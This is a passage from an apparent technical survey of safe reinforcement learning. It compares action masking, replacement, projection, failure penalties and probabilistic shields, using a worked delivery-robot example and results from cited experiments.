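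For the robot, a perfect filter has to turn "short" into "long", but it may turn "dash" into either "walk" or "detour". If "dash" becomes "walk", the robot loses nothing by learning to propose "dash", because the effect is the same as proposing "walk". Without the filter, a robot that had learned this would dash, so the theorem assumes the filter stays in place after training.

Adding a filter only after training can reduce reward. A robot that trains in the original MDP learns "short", "cross" and "dash". If the designer then adds a filter that turns "dash" into "detour", the robot earns 3.6 instead of 5.4, because it had no chance to learn that walking would earn more. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) give the same warning about shields added after training in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*.

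A designer can also count the filter as part of the policy instead of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and proves that the best return is the same either way. For algorithms that learn a stochastic policy and estimate only state values, even the training updates are identical. For algorithms that learn a deterministic policy, the two arrangements can lead to different results, and either can fall short of the optimum.

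### Whether the theorem was new

Oh and colleagues present their theorem as the first proof that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the return an agent can eventually reach, and they repeat this claim in their 2026 conference version. They know of the earlier wrapped environment, but object that it has no description of the largest safe set, and so no guarantee that the result is optimal among all safe policies.

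The objection is valid for the checkers that *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses in practice, but the paper's lemmas hold for any checker that leaves no dead ends. If the checker accepts exactly the actions in A_safe(s), the lemmas already imply that the wrapped optimum equals the best safe value, at least when each state has finitely many actions.

The underlying idea is older. Junges and colleagues wrote in 2015 that if they could compute a restriction containing every safe policy, reinforcement learning inside it would find the best one. They used a series of smaller restrictions instead, each with its own local optimum, because they allowed some risk and found no efficient way to represent the full set. Massiani and colleagues reduced the zero-risk problem to an unconstrained one in 2021, and in 2023 Miller and colleagues listed shielding among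 the methods that are both safe and optimal. Markgraf and colleagues published their result a month before the theorem on the filtered MDP.

The 2025 theorem adds a precise account of how permissive the filter must be, an extension to continuous states and actions, and the tolerance ε. The tolerance is useful because training almost never reaches an exact optimum. An agent within 0.1 of the best filtered return is also within 0.1 of the best safe value.

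### What an over-restrictive filter costs

Suppose the designer is unsure about the corridor floor and removes "walk" as well as "short" and "dash". The robot can now only take the detour, and its return falls from 5.4 to 3.6. It is still safe and still converges to the best policy the filter allows, but more training cannot recover the missing 1.8. Removing "detour" instead of "walk" would not have lowered the return, because the best safe policy never uses it. The loss depends on which actions a filter blocks, so the number of blocked actions does not predict it well.

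If the filter is too permissive because the designer forgot to remove "dash", the return rises to 8.1 and one run in ten ends in Failure. An agent that earns more than the best safe value must have found a gap in the filter, but designers of large systems seldom know that value in advance.

Filters that rely on a single backup controller are especially likely to block too much. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that can run under a trusted controller or an experimental one, and earns a reward of 1 for each step under the experimental one. In the home state, the trusted controller keeps the machine there, and the experimental controller moves it to a second state. In the second state, the experimental controller returns it home, but the trusted controller makes it crash.

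Using the experimental controller all the time is perfectly safe and, with a discount factor of 0.9, gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A common rule allows the experimental controller only if the trusted one could safely take over at the next step. Under this rule, the machine never leaves home, so its return is 0. The removal algorithm would keep the second state, since one of the actions there is safe, and so would keep the full return of 10.

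### Experiments from 2020

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* tests its wrapped environment on four small simulated tasks in which the agent sees only images. An object detector finds the positions of hazards, and the checker uses those positions to decide which actions are safe. The comparison is with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, in the unwrapped environment. The wrapped agent uses PPO too, so only the environment differs. The figures are medians over at least four training runs, and the unsafe actions are totals for the whole of training:

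| Task | Final reward, PPO alone | Final reward, wrapped | Unsafe actions, PPO alone | Unsafe actions, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs, avoid Os | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Follow a leading car | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reach a goal past hazards | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clean up messes | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In the first task, touching an O costs a point, so the reward mostly favors safe behavior, and both agents get the same score. In the car-following task, the wrapped agent earns far more than PPO alone. Wrapping cannot have raised the best achievable reward, because every policy in the wrapped environment matches one already available in the original, so PPO alone must have failed to find a good policy that the wrapped agent found. Blocking unsafe actions can make learning easier, partly because the agent has fewer states to explore.

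The cleaning task is designed to reward unsafe behavior. If the agent hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and new messes appear in its place, which the agent can clean up for extra reward. The wrapped agent never did this. But neither agent learned to do the task well, so the nearly equal rewards are weak evidence about what happens when a capable agent can no longer use an unsafe strategy that earns extra reward.

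### Experiments from 2025

Oh and colleagues use Safety Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. In the Goal task, a simulated two-wheeled robot has to reach a target without hitting pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it has to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. They train the robot with soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, using five training runs per method, each with a different random seed.

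Both filters use a fallback policy trained to avoid collisions. The value filter uses a neural network to check whether the proposed action is safe, and switches to the fallback if it is not. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the simulated robot almost comes to a stop. A stopped robot stays safe, so this filter remains valid even if the neural network is wrong.

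With the rollout filter, the robot had no safety violations in either task across all five runs. With the value filter, it had some, but fewer than with either unfiltered method. The unfiltered methods were SAC with episodes that end at the first violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which sets a budget for expected cost. SAC had the most violations on Circle, and CPO had the most on Goal.

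The filters did not reduce the robot's return. On Goal, filtered and unfiltered SAC earned about the same return after 100,000 steps, while CPO earned much less and caught up only with much longer training. On Circle, after 150,000 steps, SAC earned clearly more with the rollout filter than with the value filter or no filter, and CPO earned very little. Even at convergence, CPO only matched SAC with the value filter or no filter.

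As with the car-following task, the higher return on Circle cannot come from a better optimum. The reward favours high speed close to a wall, and Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered robot wastes much of its training on crashes.

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, and neither of these filters is perfect. The rollout filter can block a safe action if the fallback handles the next state badly, and the value filter sometimes blocks safe actions and sometimes allows unsafe ones. The results therefore suggest that a good approximation can be enough on these two tasks, but they do not measure how far either filter falls short of the best safe value, which is unknown.

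The count of violations also covers only the training of the robot's task policy. The fallback policy had already trained in a simulator for 2 million steps, twenty times as many as the robot then spent on Goal. A designer can reuse the filter for other tasks without repeating this training, as long as the robot's dynamics and the failure states stay the same.

### Penalising failure instead

A simpler approach keeps every action and subtracts a penalty p from the reward when the robot arrives in Failure. The robot arrives one step after its last choice, so the penalty counts for 0.9p at the time of that choice. At Ledge, crossing is then worth 10 − 0.045p and creeping is worth 8 − 0.009p. At Corridor, dashing is worth 9 − 0.09p and walking is still worth 6. The best route depends on the penalty:

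| Penalty | Best route | Probability of Failure | Return before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 56 | short, then cross | 0.05 | 9 |
| about 56 to 222 | short, then creep | 0.01 | 7.2 |
| above about 222 | long, then walk | 0 | 5.4 |

The robot still takes the ledge when the penalty for failure is 100, ten times the largest reward in the MDP. When the penalty is above 222, penalising failure leads to the same policy and return as removing unsafe actions.

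The threshold grows as the risk shrinks. If creeping failed once in a million tries, the penalty would have to exceed about 2.2 million, because the robot would gain the same extra reward with a much smaller chance of incurring the penalty. The removal algorithm gives the same result at every positive level of risk.

If a finite MDP has a safe policy, a large enough finite penalty makes every unsafe deterministic stationary policy worse than the best safe one. This is because there are only finitely many such policies, and each unsafe one has a positive chance of incurring the penalty. Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result for systems without randomness, which may be continuous, provided there is a limit on how long failure can take once it is unavoidable.

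This delay greatly weakens the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 50 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its nominal size, so the designer has to make it almost 200 times larger to compensate. In one simulation by Massiani and colleagues, a satellite earns a reward of 1 for each step near its target height, with a discount factor of 0.6. The penalty for crashing or drifting out of range had to reach 111 before the optimal policy was safe wherever safety was possible.

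Miller and colleagues give a formula for a penalty that is certain to be large enough when rewards are never negative:

penalty = r_max / (q γⁿ (1 − γ)),

where r_max is the largest reward, n is the number of states, and q is the smallest probability of any possible path of n steps. For the robot, r_max is 10, n is 5 and q is 0.01, which gives a penalty of about 17,000. If the designer knows only that no transition has a probability below 0.01, then q could be as low as 0.01⁵, and the formula gives 1.7 trillion.

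Such large penalties slow down training, but small ones lead to unsafe policies, so Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest sufficient penalty. For problems without discounting, their formula multiplies the range of rewards by the longest expected time to finish and divides by the environment's controllability. Controllability is the smallest difference that switching between two policies can make to the chance of finishing safely. It is zero for the delivery robot, because walking and taking the detour are equally safe, so the formula gives no finite penalty even though a finite one would be enough. In practice, their algorithm estimates the penalty from the rewards and values it observes during training.

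Nangue Tasse and colleagues call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of failure, even if that probability is above zero. A large penalty therefore still leads to a sensible policy when every option carries some risk. In that case, the removal algorithm would delete the initial state and leave the robot with nothing to do.

But a penalty cannot reliably enforce a chosen risk limit. Under a limit of 0.02, the best policy mixes crossing with creeping. Mixing is optimal for the robot only if the designer sets the penalty at about 56, which gives crossing and creeping the same value. But every mixture is then optimal, including crossing every time, which breaks the limit. Massiani and colleagues show with a similar example that some optimal policies can break the limit even under the ideal penalty.

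Unlike penalising failure, removing actions requires the designer to know before training starts which outcomes are possible. But a penalised agent must fail before it can learn from the penalty. If the robot creeps along the ledge 50 times, it has a 61 per cent chance of never falling, and until it falls, even a penalty of a trillion has no effect on what it learns.

A sufficient penalty also does not guarantee that a trained neural network will be safe, since its policy may not be optimal. Miller and colleagues trained networks to switch between two controllers in simulated vehicles, using their formula with episode length in place of the number of states. They tested each network after every round of training, discarded the unsafe versions, and kept the best of the rest.

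## Removing, replacing or correcting an unsafe action

A designer who has computed the safe actions still has to decide how to stop a learning program from taking an unsafe one. The designer can hide the unsafe action from the program (masking), carry out some safe action instead (replacement), or carry out the nearest safe action (projection). *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts 47 papers into these three groups. If the check accepts every safe action, the best safe value remains achievable in all three cases, as in the wrapped environment. The methods differ in how easily a program learns a policy that achieves it.

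### Three changes to the transition function

As before, C(s) is the set of safe actions in state s. All three methods leave P(s, a) unchanged when a is in C(s). When a is unsafe:

- Masking makes P(s, a) undefined.
- Replacement changes P(s, a) to Σ ρ(b | s) P(s, b), where the sum runs over the actions b in C(s) and ρ is a fixed rule for choosing among them.
- Projection changes P(s, a) to P(s, b), where b is the action in C(s) closest to a.

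Rewards change in the same way. Only masking leaves an action undefined, so only it gives a refinement by restriction. The other two methods keep all the actions and give the unsafe ones new effects. The rule ρ may pick a safe action at random or always use the same "failsafe" action, such as braking.

If an unsafe action is always replaced by the same safe action, it becomes a duplicate of that action. An MDP homomorphism can then merge the duplicates, which gives the masked MDP. Random replacement is different because an even mixture of walking and taking the detour is not a duplicate of either.

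Heck and colleagues distinguish pre-shields, which are filters that offer the agent a set of permitted choices, from post-shields, which change the agent's choice. Any post-shield determines a pre-shield that permits the choices the post-shield does not change. Constructing a post-shield from a pre-shield requires an extra rule for handling forbidden choices.

Suppose a half-trained delivery robot at Corridor walks with probability 0.3, takes the detour with probability 0.2 and dashes with probability 0.5. Masking removes "dash" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5. Projection needs a distance between actions, and a finite list of actions may not have one. Here the designer could measure distance by speed, which would make walking the safe action closest to dashing.

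| Method | Probability of walking | Probability of detour | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.60 | 0.40 | 5.2 |
| Random replacement | 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.1 |
| Replacement by "detour" | 0.30 | 0.70 | 4.6 |
| Projection by speed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.6 |

These differences disappear once the robot learns to walk every time, which earns 6 under every method.

### Steering angles

Many robots choose actions from a continuous range instead of a list. Suppose a robot can steer up to 30 degrees either way, but only angles up to 10 degrees either way are safe. If it proposes 24 degrees, projection changes the angle to 10, random replacement picks a random angle from −10 to 10, and a failsafe might steer straight ahead.

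A program cannot cross angles off a list one by one, so Krasowski and colleagues propose a continuous version of masking that shrinks the whole range to fit the safe one. This divides every angle by three, so 24 degrees becomes 8 and 6 degrees becomes 2. Each proposed angle produces a different safe angle, and together they cover exactly the safe angles, which has the same effect as removing the unsafe actions and renaming the rest.

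This version requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. If an obstacle on one side makes the safe range −10 to 20 degrees, the largest range centred on zero that fits inside it is still −10 to 10. The robot loses a third of its safe angles, possibly including the best one.

The methods also change what the robot explores. If its proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 degrees, projection puts about 16 per cent of its actions exactly on each edge of the safe range. Random replacement spreads the same probability over the whole range. Krasowski and colleagues found that actions on the edge often led to states with few safe actions, so a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave the agent with very little choice.

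### Which action gets the credit

When the robot proposes "dash" and the filter carries out "detour" instead, the robot receives a reward of 4. The learning program can record that reward as the result of either the dash or the detour.

The right choice depends on the algorithm. An on-policy algorithm, such as PPO, learns from actions its current policy has just chosen. It raises the probability of actions that do better than average and lowers that of the others. For the half-trained robot above, with "detour" as the replacement, the average reward is 4.6. Proposing "dash" earns 4, so the algorithm should make "dash" less likely.

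Suppose the program stores a score for each action and computes probabilities from the scores with the usual softmax formula. If it credits the proposed action, the expected changes in the scores are proportional to 0.42 for "walk", −0.12 for "detour" and −0.30 for "dash", which is the correct policy gradient in the filtered MDP. If it credits the executed action, the changes are 0.42, −0.42 and 0, because the decrease that should apply to "dash" is applied to "detour" instead.

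Krasowski and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to hover at a fixed point. Rewards were negative, so values closer to zero are better. With random replacement and a finite list of actions, PPO scored −0.13 when it credited the reward to the proposed action and −0.42 when it credited the reward to the executed one. The filter intervened in 2 per cent of steps in the first case and 82 per cent in the second.

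Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another policy chose, so training them on the executed action causes fewer problems. In the same test, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), an off-policy algorithm, scored −0.19 when trained on the proposed action and −0.18 when trained on the executed one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the part of the program that estimates future reward, on the executed action. This advice suits algorithms like TD3 better than it suits PPO.

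Masking avoids the question for finite lists of actions, because the proposed and executed actions are always the same. But the program must also apply the mask when it estimates future reward. Q-learning estimates the return from each action in each state, and updates each estimate using the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose all the estimates start at 20. The robot never tries the masked action "dash", so the estimate for "dash" stays at 20. If the program includes that estimate in the maximum, it will always value "long" at 0.9 × 20 = 18, although the best return from "long" is 5.4.

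A program can also replace an unsafe action with the safe action that currently has the highest estimated value. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with Q-learning. If the program credits the executed action and uses only safe actions in its updates, this is close to masking. If it credits the proposed action, the effect of "dash" changes whenever the estimates do. The theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes a fixed filter, so it does not cover that case.

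### When many proposals have the same effect

Under projection, proposals of 15, 20 and 25 degrees all make the robot steer at 10, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Suppose the best angle is 4 degrees and the robot currently proposes 20. A small change to the proposal does not change the return, so the gradient is correctly zero, but it does not move the proposal towards 4.

This mainly affects algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3, which follow the slope of the critic's estimates. A stochastic policy sometimes proposes angles inside the safe range. With a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 5, about 2 per cent of proposals fall below 10 degrees, and these give some information about which way to move. The gradient estimate remains unbiased, but learning may be slow.

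When an action has several components, projection removes only the part of the gradient that points straight out of the safe set, so the program can still learn to move along the edge. At a corner, where two or more limits apply at once, projection removes more of the gradient.

Aliasing also explains why these algorithms can learn differently when the projection is part of the policy instead of the environment. With the projection in the environment, the critic's estimates should be flat outside the safe range, but an imperfect critic rarely learns a perfectly flat estimate, and its errors can still change the policy. These errors have no effect there if the projection is in the policy, because the program multiplies the critic's slope by the projection's slope, which is exactly zero outside the safe range.

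Markgraf and colleagues compared the environment version with the policy version on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and an energy management system, with seven training runs for each setting. With TD3, the environment version did clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the policy version did slightly better. Several runs of the policy version never converged.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the square of the correction. A proposal of 20 degrees then receives a larger penalty than one of 15, so the robot learns to make proposals closer to the safe range. Once its proposals are within that range, it can learn from the ordinary reward to choose 4 degrees.

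This penalty does not lower the best achievable return, because for any policy that relies on corrections, there is another that proposes the corrected actions directly, with the same effects and no penalty. This holds for a penalty of any size, which is not true of a penalty for reaching Failure.

With such remedies, the policy version matched or beat the environment version on all four tasks but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. One of the remedies, a second critic that estimates future penalties, was new. It lets the program account for later corrections as well as the current one.

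### Removing the filter after training

A robot whose filter turns "dash" into "walk" has no reason to prefer proposing "walk", so it may dash once the filter is gone. A small penalty for each correction gives it a reason. With a penalty of 0.1, proposing "dash" is worth 5.9 and proposing "walk" is worth 6.

Masking does not solve this problem, because the program never tries the hidden action and so gets no evidence that it is bad. If the designer later removes the mask, the probability of dashing depends on the score that "dash" had at the start, or on what a neural network infers from other states.

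Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. Their filter predicts the drone's path and makes the smallest correction that keeps it safe. They trained PPO with and without the filter, using five random seeds for each setting, and tested each trained policy from 100 starting points. The filtered runs also began only in states from which the filter could find a safe path. The highest possible return was 250:

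| Training method | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
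| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With a small penalty, the drone depended almost completely on the filter. A penalty of 10 let it keep its return when the filter was removed, but not its safety: every trained policy violated the constraints without the filter, even with a penalty of 100. (The few violations during filtered training occurred because the filter treated its limits as slightly flexible.)

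Training with the filter raised the filtered return by 7 per cent compared with plain training, but by only 2 per cent compared with the best penalty for violations. The second difference is small, given standard deviations of around 14. The clearer benefits were far fewer violations during training and less chattering, in which a controller repeatedly pushes against the filter and makes the drone jerk. Each training step took about five times as long, although the drone needed only 40 per cent as many steps to reach a return of 200.

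On a real drone, the average return, out of a maximum of 375, was 263.5 after plain training, 311.7 after training with a penalty for violations, and 316.1 after training with the filter and a correction penalty of 1.

### The 2022 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three methods on the hovering quadrotor and an upright pendulum. They used five algorithms with ten random seeds each, and every method relied on the same set of safe states. On the pendulum, almost every combination did well. The quadrotor separated them more clearly. These are average rewards after training, with the program crediting the proposed action and paying no penalty for corrections:

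| Algorithm | Actions | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | finite | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| PPO | finite | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| PPO | continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| TD3 | continuous | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The fifth algorithm, SAC, scored −0.15 with random replacement and −0.20 with projection.

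No filtered agent violated the safety requirement. Without a filter, TD3 and continuous PPO scored −0.90 and −0.86, with violation rates of about 95 per cent. But PPO with a finite list scored −0.11 without a filter and had no violations in the final test, so filtering did not always improve the trained policy.

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement worked best on average, but this is based largely on one task, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between test runs. For PPO with finite actions, the standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.16. A constant penalty for corrections often helped, raising continuous PPO with random replacement from −0.39 to −0.28, but TD3 with random replacement fell slightly, from −0.19 to −0.21.

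### Choosing for finite and continuous actions

For a finite list of actions, masking is the simplest choice when the program can check every one. It needs no measure of distance between actions and no decision about which action to credit. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, masked agents in the lava world earned high rewards early in training. The quadrotor results favour random replacement, but the scores for masking varied too much to support a firm conclusion. If checking every action takes too long, the program can instead replace unsafe actions with a failsafe, which requires only one check per step, however long the list is.

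For continuous actions, no method performed best with every algorithm. Shrinking the range worked best with TD3, but it suits only safe sets that are close to a centred box. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a controller that computes it, partly because small rounding errors can leave the program unable to find any safe action. A failsafe is easier to build, and with continuous PPO it scored −0.27, better than any of the three methods in the table. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), however, suggests projection for continuous actions, and the safe action with the highest estimated value for finite action sets.

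If a designer uses projection, Markgraf and colleagues' results favour starting with projection in the environment, since that version needs less computation and converges more reliably. A penalty for corrections is worth trying, but its size needs testing. With advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy algorithm, the penalty considerably improved the pendulum and quadrotor results but slightly worsened navigation, where the shortest safe route passes close to the obstacles.

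## Rules that depend on history or allow a limited risk

Masking, replacement and projection all need a list of the safe actions in each state. Categorical safety provides such a list, but under some other requirements, whether an action is acceptable in a given state can change over time.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call a policy safe if, whenever the experiment ends, the agent can still return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. In their small example, one policy takes action a twice and then alternates between b and a, and it is safe when that probability is set at 0.8. Another takes a once and then repeats c forever, and it ends with probability 1 in a state it cannot leave. Both policies take a in the starting state and pass through a state B, so a designer cannot label that action or that state safe or unsafe.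 Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of policies, because it also depends on how often the agent visits a state.

The delivery robot has the same problem if it makes more than one delivery. Suppose Goal has an extra action, "return", which leads back to Start with reward 0, and the robot has a risk limit of 0.03 for its whole working life. Creeping along the ledge on three deliveries has a risk of 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.0297, which is within the limit. A fourth time raises the risk to about 0.039, which is above it. Deleting "creep" rules out even the three uses that the limit allows, but keeping it lets the robot creep on every delivery until it falls.

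### Tracking a rule with an automaton

When a rule refers to the past, a designer can track it with a finite automaton. An automaton has a finite set of states, one of them the starting state, and a function Δ that gives its next state from its present state and the latest event. Running it alongside the MDP gives a product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state. Actions and rewards stay the same, and action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability

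P(s, a)(s′) if q′ = Δ(q, e), and 0 otherwise,

where e is the event of moving from s to s′ by action a. The pair contains everything the rule needs to know about the past, so the designer can run the removal algorithm on the product as if it were any other MDP.

Suppose the robot makes repeated deliveries under categorical safety, so it always uses the corridor and never dashes. The hospital relaxes its noise rule so that the robot may walk there, but not on two deliveries in a row. The automaton has two states, Quiet and Noisy, and starts in Quiet. "Walk" moves it to Noisy, "detour" moves it to Quiet, and every other action leaves it unchanged. In the product, the rule deletes "walk" from (Corridor, Noisy) but not from (Corridor, Quiet).

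The best policy now alternates between walking and taking the detour, for a return of 17.1. A robot with no memory would have to take the detour every time to obey the rule, for a return of 13.3. If it had any fixed chance of walking, it would eventually walk twice in a row.

If the hospital closes the detour, (Corridor, Noisy) becomes a dead end. The removal algorithm deletes it, then (Start, Noisy), and then the action "return" from (Goal, Noisy). The robot delivers one parcel and stays at Goal.

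A check that looks only one step ahead would miss this. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses such a check. Before each action, the program tries out the next step of the automaton, and if that step breaks the rule, it moves on to the agent's next best action. This works when some permitted action always exists, as in the paper's experiments. For example, one rule forbids an agent to move left, right, left and right in succession, but the agent can always do something else. With the detour closed, the same check would let the robot return to Start and then leave it in the corridor with no permitted action.

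Showing the automaton's state to the learning program can also help it learn. Quint and colleagues tested this on twelve Safety Gym tasks, with an automaton that tracked how close the robot was to a hazard. The robots accumulated less cost during training on eleven of the tasks. Total reward was higher on seven tasks and lower on five.

The product can have as many states as the number of MDP states times the number of automaton states, but a program need not store them all. In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) update the automaton as the agent moves. In their Minecraft-like world, lava is off limits until the agent has collected wood and then visited a workbench, where it could build a bridge. But they enforce such rules with penalties, so their agents can still break them.

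*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) specifies that this approach covers regular safety properties. These are rules for which every violation becomes definite after finitely many steps, and for which a finite automaton can recognise the sequences that have broken the rule. The probability of breaking the rule then equals the probability of reaching a violating automaton state in the product. One of the paper's tests uses the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. The submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and the automaton that counts those steps has 31 states.

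### A limit that no list of actions expresses

An automaton that counts to three would handle the robot's limit on creeping, but counting does not help with a single delivery. With a risk limit of 0.03, the best policy again mixes creeping with crossing, this time in equal parts, which gives a return of 8.1.

No set of permitted actions leads to this policy. If only "creep" is available at Ledge, the return is at most 7.2. If "cross" is available, with or without "creep", a robot that maximises reward crosses every time, and its risk is 0.05.

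One solution is to randomise the restriction. Heck and colleagues point out that Dräger and colleagues define a permissive strategy as a probability distribution over sets of actions. At Ledge, the designer could offer only "creep" half the time and both actions the other half. The robot's risk is then at most 0.03 whatever it does, and its best return is 8.1. But the designer has to work out the right probabilities beforehand.

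### Thresholds on single actions

A cheaper approach is to judge each action by its own risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute a value val(s, a) for each action, which is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve after taking a in s. Their shield permits a if

δ · val(s, a) ≤ the smallest val(s, b) over all actions b in s,

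where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield permits everything. The result is a refinement by restriction, and it creates no dead ends because the safest action in each state always stays.

At Ledge, creeping has a value of 0.01 and crossing 0.05, so the shield permits crossing if δ is at most 0.2. But at Start, "long" has a value of 0 and "short" 0.01, so any positive δ rules out "short", as categorical safety does. An additive version avoids this by limiting the difference between an action's risk and the lowest available risk.

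Neither version limits the total risk. With an additive threshold of 0.01, the robot may take "short" and creep on every delivery, because each decision adds only 0.01 to the lowest achievable risk. Over 100 deliveries, its probability of falling is 63 per cent. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may lead to failure with high probability, because they calculate val as if the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. Assuming the worst choices instead might block every action in some states.

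Even a few steps can exceed a risk limit. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent faces two optional risks of 0.1 in sequence, then an unavoidable risk of 0.1. Taking one optional risk gives a total of 0.19, and taking both gives 0.271. Under a limit of 0.2, the agent may take the second optional risk only if it declined the first. A shield that uses only the current state cannot distinguish these cases.

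These shields can still be useful in practice. Jansen and colleagues tested theirs on the arcade game Pac-Man, where it checked ten steps ahead for collisions with ghosts. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during 300 training episodes from 4 to 84 per cent. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent won no games with or without the shield, because checking ten steps ahead gave too little warning that the agent was being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16 to 71 per cent.

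### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

The categorical shield makes every policy safe and leaves safe policies unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that with a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some MDPs have no shield that does both. This holds even for shields that use the whole history, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions.

The paper's example allows a risk of failure of up to 0.5. From the initial state, a fair coin toss sends the agent to Left or Right. In either place it can take a careful action, which never fails, or a reckless one, which always fails. Being reckless in only one place carries a risk of 0.5, which is allowed, but being reckless in both raises the risk to 1.

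Suppose a shield has both properties, and apply it to the policy that is reckless in both places. The shield must change this policy somewhere. If it does so at Left, consider an agent that is reckless at Left but would have been careful at Right. When this agent reaches Left, its history and proposed action are the same as those of the agent that is reckless in both places, so the shield changes its action too and thereby interferes with a safe policy. The same argument applies to a change at Right.

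For other limits, Heck and colleagues add extra outcomes before the coin toss. They choose the probabilities so that the whole policy meets the new limit if and only if the part that follows these outcomes has a risk of at most 0.5.

Shields have difficulty enforcing a risk limit because the limit applies to all branches of a policy together, while a shield acts on one branch at a time. If a shield leaves two policies unchanged, it must also leave unchanged any policy that acts like one or the other at every step. That policy may exceed the risk limit even if the first two stay within it, just as merging two safe restrictions can bring back an unsafe combination.

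### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield that has to decide at Left must assume something about Right. Heck and colleagues construct two shields from opposite assumptions. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent makes the safest choices in every branch it did not enter. It keeps a running total called the incurred risk,

Σ Pr(hₖ) [Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) − V_min(sₖ)],

where the sum runs over the decisions so far. Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the path up to decision k, V_min(sₖ) is the lowest achievable risk at that point, and Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) is the lowest achievable risk after the agent's choice dₖ, which may be random. The shield permits a choice if the total stays within the limit minus V_min at the initial state. Otherwise it allows only the safest actions.

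For the delivery robot with a limit of 0.03, "short" adds 0.01 to the total, and crossing with probability c adds another 0.04c. So the shield permits any policy with c up to 0.5, including the best one.

It also permits some unsafe policies. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at Start to choose its route, which adds only 0.005 to the total. Crossing every time at Ledge brings the total to 0.025, and dashing half the time at Corridor brings it to 0.03. Both are allowed. Because each branch can use nearly the whole limit, the robot's overall risk reaches 0.05.

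The pessimistic shield permits a risky choice only if that choice and the agent's earlier ones guarantee that the limit holds, even if the agent makes the most dangerous choices later and in other branches. This makes every policy safe, but it can lead to strange decisions. The most dangerous policy for the robot has a risk of 0.1. Taking "short" lowers the worst case only to 0.05, which is still above the limit, so the shield blocks it. After "long", the shield lets the robot dash with probability 0.3. The robot may therefore dash at a risk of 0.03 but may not creep at a risk of 0.01, and its best return is 6.21 instead of 8.1.

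A saturated shield is safe and cannot permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the coin example, one saturated shield permits recklessness only at Left, another permits it only at Right, and others divide the permission between Left and Right. None of these permits everything that another does, so the designer must choose. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit, but the general proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method for building one.

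One way to approximate a saturated shield is to start with the categorical one and add choices from a log of an agent's behaviour. After each addition, a program computes the risk of the most dangerous policy that the shield permits, and undoes the addition if that risk exceeds the limit. The order matters, because a useless risky choice early in the log can use up some of the allowed risk that a useful one needs later.

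The program can also do this while the agent is running, but it must wait until a run ends before changing the shield. If it updated the shield immediately, an agent would gain permission to be reckless at whichever of Left or Right it reached, so an agent that is reckless everywhere would fail every time.

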